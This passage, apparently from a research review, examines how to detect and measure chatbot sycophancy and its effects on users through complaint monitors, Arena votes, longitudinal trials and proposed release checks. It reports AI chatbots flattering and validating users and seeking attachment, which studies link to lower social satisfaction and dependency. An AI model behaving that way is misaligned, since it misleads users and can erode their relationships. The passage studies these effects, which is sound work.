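They built a monitor that could have picked this up early. It sorts posts into topics, takes a topic's past frequency as a baseline and checks new posts against it every day. They set it so that the chance of ever getting a false alert was at most 10% if the topic never rose more than 5% above its baseline. When they ran it on the old posts in order, it raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, about six months before the sycophantic update. However, they chose the therapy topic in hindsight, and a version using topics learned from ChatGPT's first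 16 weeks never raised an alert. The monitor also tracks what people write about ChatGPT, not how it behaves, so more posts about therapy could mean that the model had become more validating or only that more people had started using it for therapy.

### When users become harder to please

Even an unchanged chatbot can attract more criticism over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) covers 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models. It includes only models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes rating both replies bad rose by 1.71 points a month for the same pairs of models. For 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher, so new, more critical voters can't fully explain the rise.

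The voters' preferences between models were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model in each pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Testers therefore have good reason to compare a new version side by side with an old one instead of judging it alone. The steadiness also suggests a way to correct user feedback, which is to collect new feedback on the old version. Suppose users marked 8% of a version's replies as flattering last year, and now mark 11% of the same version's replies and 12% of its successor's. Three of the four points between 8% and 12% come from a change in the users. The Arena votes were about overall quality, so tolerance for flattery may have changed at a different speed.

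App store ratings are harder to interpret. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, matched 210,840 reviews of the Character AI app to the version in use at the time. The average rating rose or fell by about 0.3 stars from one version to the next. But unhappy reviewers complained about content filters, login failures, advertisements and bugs as well as the chatbot's behaviour, so a fall in ratings is weak evidence that the model itself had changed.

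### Checking complaints against measurements

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether the volume of complaints follows measured sycophancy from one version to the next. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) comes closest, testing the claim that OpenAI's newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman sent the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotional conversations, five times each, and an automated grader scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 respectively, differences that could easily be chance. The score for recognition of a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

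Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy, but their evidence is too weak to support this. The empathy scores were so near the top of the scale that there was little room for a difference to show. They tested GPT-5-mini, whereas OpenAI named gpt-5-main as GPT-4o's successor. Their grader is a product of the first author's company, and they did not check it against human experts. Surge's evaluators, who didn't know which model they were talking to, sometimes found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent than GPT-5, so the users may have noticed a real difference.

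A better study would run the same sycophancy test on every dated version of a chatbot and count the complaints about flattery made while each version was live. Outsiders can collect the complaints, but only the developer still has all the versions.

Without such a study, disputes over whether AI has become less sycophantic are hard to settle. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* reported that Reddit users were divided on this in September 2026. Users said that recent versions of ChatGPT felt less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but the journalist Becca Caddy asked whether the flattery had declined or had only become harder to spot. Caddy tried five ways of making ChatGPT flatter and agree.

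Neither users' impressions nor five attempts can answer that question. If ChatGPT flatters in 5% of its replies, someone who reads 100 replies a week will see about five examples and may conclude that nothing has changed. Prompts written to provoke flattery should succeed more often, but even if each had a 20% chance, all five would fail to provoke it about a third of the time. The users who saw no improvement were also comparing ChatGPT with their memory of a version that OpenAI had withdrawn 16 months earlier, and their standards had probably risen since.

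## Studies that follow users over time

Complaints and testers' verdicts show what people think of a chatbot, which may have little to do with how it affects them. Someone who enjoys hearing that they were right in every quarrel could lose friends over the following months without ever blaming the chatbot. Studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann measured effects on people's judgement, but only immediately after a conversation. Those effects might fade by the next day, or build up if people hear the same thing every evening. Researchers can find out only by returning to the same people later.

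*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns against treating different measurements as interchangeable. Repeated endorsement is chatbot behavior, asking the chatbot for more advice is a change in use, and lower satisfaction with human relationships is an outcome for the user. A new version can flatter users more without making them worse off, so a rise in sycophancy scores isn't enough to show harm.

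### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The best-known trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,539 people, gave them special ChatGPT accounts, and asked them to use the accounts for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of those recruited, 981 finished.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots and one of three kinds of daily task, which made nine groups of about 109. The chatbots were text only, a voice with a distant, professional personality, and a voice with a more engaging personality than ChatGPT's default. The tasks were to discuss a personal question, a practical question or any topic. Participants answered questionnaires before and after the trial on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic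 use. The trial didn't vary sycophancy, and the engaging voice was the closest it came to doing so.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* notes that the updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the measured outcomes. An earlier analysis had seemed more favourable to voice. In the companion study *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after controlling for how long people used the chatbot.

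That adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the chatbot may itself affect how long people stay. Suppose a voice has no effect on loneliness but keeps ordinary users talking for ten minutes a day, instead of five with text, while lonely users talk for ten minutes to any chatbot. Among people who talked for ten minutes, the text users would all be lonely and the voice users would be a mixture, so the voice would appear to reduce loneliness.

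The widely reported link between heavy use and worse outcomes is a correlation. People who used the chatbot for longer tended to socialise less by the end than at the start (r = −0.217), so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. The trial didn't assign anyone to heavier use, and people who socialised less at the start used the chatbot slightly more (r = −0.09). Someone going through a bad month might withdraw from friends and talk to ChatGPT more. Overall, participants ended the study less lonely and socialising less, but every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

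The lack of significant effects doesn't rule out small ones. For a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, the standard formula, with the same false-alarm risk and power as before, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With about 327 people per chatbot, the trial could reliably detect differences of about 0.22, or somewhat smaller ones where people's starting scores predict their final scores well. Only 39% of recruits finished, and those who had a bad experience with one of the chatbots may have been more likely to leave, which makes the results less certain.

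### The heaviest users

Phang and colleagues also used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of ChatGPT, for three months. Users counted as heavy if they ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any one day.

Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional conversations came largely from the top tenth, and for a few people they made up more than half of their conversations. Among those with at least 14 days of use, emotional content mostly stayed level or declined, but it rose in a small group. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the rise.

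A survey of heavy users and a random sample of other voice users drew 4,076 replies. Both groups reported some distress at changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more. An update therefore probably matters most to a small group whose experience barely affects the average.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial most directly relevant to sycophancy. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, so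 that approval could do harm.

All three chatbots ran on the same November 2024 version of GPT-4o but had different instructions. Because the model tends to agree with users by default, the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. This gave them the neutral comparison that the experiments by Cheng and colleagues lacked.

The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. A minus sign means a lower score with the sycophantic chatbot.

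| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to seek advice from the chatbot relative to close friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |

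People who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. Their average satisfaction with their social lives was 5.51 on a 7-point scale, versus 5.70 in the neutral group. They saw other people just as much, and their mood was no worse. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard people judged their friends by. Users felt almost as understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, versus 0.56 in the neutral group.

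This is the best evidence that sycophancy affects people beyond the conversation, but it is modest. Three of the four main outcomes showed no effect, and the researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure. The choice of topics may have enlarged the effects, while the lack of memory between conversations may have reduced them. The effects weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties, so more people may be at risk than the small group of heavy emotional users that Phang and colleagues found.

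In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best. People did not cite useful advice more often as a reason for choosing it than for choosing the others. A company choosing between these chatbots based on brief comparisons would have picked the one that left people less satisfied with their social lives.

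### Appeal that fades and attachment that grows

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest. This trait is related to sycophancy, but a chatbot can have it and still disagree with the user, so the results apply to sycophancy only by analogy.

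The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponds to this behaviour. By adding or subtracting different amounts of it, they made five versions of the model, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely warm). They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for four weeks, with a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday, and 89% finished.

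At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the advantage had fallen to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. At the rates Kirk and colleagues report, the advantage averaged about 10 points in the first week and 5 in the fourth, so a one-week A/B test would have shown about twice the advantage that remained three weeks later.

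Attachment changed in the opposite direction. Users' sadness at ending conversations grew in all groups, and faster with the warm versions, while their feeling that the chatbot understood them declined. People who had used a warm version were also 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship. Yet using a warm version for a month made no measurable difference to their emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05) or social health (0.04, with a margin of 0.06).

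Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, which implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. The category describes trends in questionnaire answers and isn't a diagnosis. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the end of the trial may explain part of the pattern.

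People assigned emotional topics also ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that political discussion improved emotional health and emotional discussion had no effect. An update that leads people to talk more about personal matters could therefore affect their emotional health even if its replies to any given message are no more sycophantic.

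### Smaller trials and longer panels

Other trials have found little effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, twice the size of the effects Ibrahim and colleagues found.

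Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly without assigning them anything, can last much longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who didn't return, but people may still have turned to the chatbot because their lives were getting worse. The analysis relates wellbeing to how people used chatbots, not to changes in the model, and a company can change its model several times in a year.

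### Why these studies haven't served as a release check

The first obstacle is that a trial can take longer than a model stays in use. OpenAI reassigned the name for ChatGPT's current model to a new model six times between May and November 2026, at intervals of 23 to 62 days. In two of the five intervals, a four-week trial started on release day would still have been running when OpenAI replaced the model. A trial used as a release check would have to finish before the release, and recruiting participants would add further weeks.

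The model can also change during the study. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT itself, and Kirgis and colleagues got opposite results two months apart under the same model name. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dated model version with their own instructions. This makes it easier to tell what caused an effect, but their chatbot differs from the product people use at home.

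Successive versions of a chatbot usually differ much less than a deliberately sycophantic chatbot differs from one with its validating language removed, so a trial comparing successive versions needs far more people.

| Effect to detect, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.20, as between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots | about 390 |
| 0.05, if an update has a quarter of that effect | about 6,300 |
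| 0.02, if an update has a tenth of that effect | about 39,000 |

Harm to a few people is even harder to detect. If an update lowered the wellbeing of 1% of users by half a standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by 0.005 standard deviations, and detecting that would take over 600,000 people per group. A trial of 1,364 ordinary users would include about two who show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, based on OpenAI's estimate of how common this is. A trial could instead recruit only people at risk.

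Companies could find such people in their own data, but outsiders can't. Phang and colleagues also argue that a company shouldn't run experiments on users' emotional wellbeing unless the users know about them and opt in. A company can compare clicks on two versions without asking anyone, so measuring wellbeing is slower and more expensive even for companies.

A partial solution is to run a slow trial once and use it to interpret quick tests. Kirk and colleagues had a grader score 100 models for relationship-seeking on the same scale as the five versions in their trial. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, while attachment peaked at about 0.5. A company could score a candidate update in an afternoon and use the trial's curve to estimate its likely effect on attachment. An increase from 0.28 to 0.5 would be a warning, but one from 0.5 to 1 might reduce attachment, since people disliked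 the most intense version. However, the curve comes from one model over one month, and nobody has drawn one for sycophancy.

### Tying outcomes to versions

The cleanest design would extend an A/B test. When a company releases an update, it would keep a small random group of users on the old version for several months and survey both groups about their relationships, wellbeing and reliance on the chatbot. To detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, the company would need about 39,000 replies from each group. If one person in ten answered, it would need to invite about 390,000 people to each group's survey, and each set of invitations would reach less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025.

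The company would have to freeze the old version's system prompt as well as its model, and release the group early if either version proved harmful. It could invite volunteers and then randomise among them, which would address the objection about consent but make the sample less typical. There is no known published example of such a group for sycophancy or wellbeing, though companies may have run them privately. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) reviews ways to gather long-term data on how people use AI, including field studies, simulated users and controlled trials, which typically last weeks.

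A second design needs less help from the company. Researchers survey the same people before and after an announced update, and also survey users of a chatbot that didn't change. If satisfaction with friendships falls from 5.7 to 5.5 in the first group and from 5.7 to 5.6 in the second, the second group's drop might reflect the time of year, which leaves a drop of 0.1 to attribute to the update. This assumes both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Companies often announce an update only on the day of its release, so the survey would have to run every few weeks all year. No study of this kind has turned up either. Phang and colleagues came close, since they linked survey replies to accounts, and a second survey after an update would have completed the design.

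The third design uses a sudden withdrawal as a natural experiment. The April 2025 rollback was a poor opportunity because people had the faulty version for less than a week. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 was a better one, but researchers have studied it through users' posts and recollections. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined posts from the first 48 hours and found that 78.4% of Japanese posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, compared with 38.2% of English posts. These figures describe how people reacted to losing the model, but two days is too short to show whether they were better or worse off without it.

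Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, covered a longer period. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners and looked for a break in the trend at the release. The tone had been growing slightly more positive and then began to decline. But they began collecting the posts in October, partly from lists of the forum's highest-scoring and newest posts, so posts from before August were more likely to come from the high-scoring list. This may have made the earlier mood look better than it was. They also ran a survey, but they kept only 43 replies and relied on people's memories because it took place after the change.

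OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, as Keeman and Keeman note, while free users stayed on GPT-5, which created a better natural experiment. Researchers who had surveyed both groups before August could have compared how their wellbeing changed over the following weeks. The comparison would have to include all paying users, because those who went back to GPT-4o were probably the most attached to it.

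Even then, the result would mix the effect of GPT-5's manner with the shock of losing GPT-4o. Some posts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* came from people who had built their work around GPT-4o and would have been upset by almost any replacement. Lee and colleagues also found that people whose companions changed wrote instructions to restore the old personality or moved the companion to another company's chatbot. A survey would have to ask people which chatbot they were using, since some of those counted as having switched to GPT-5 would have spent the autumn using a different one.
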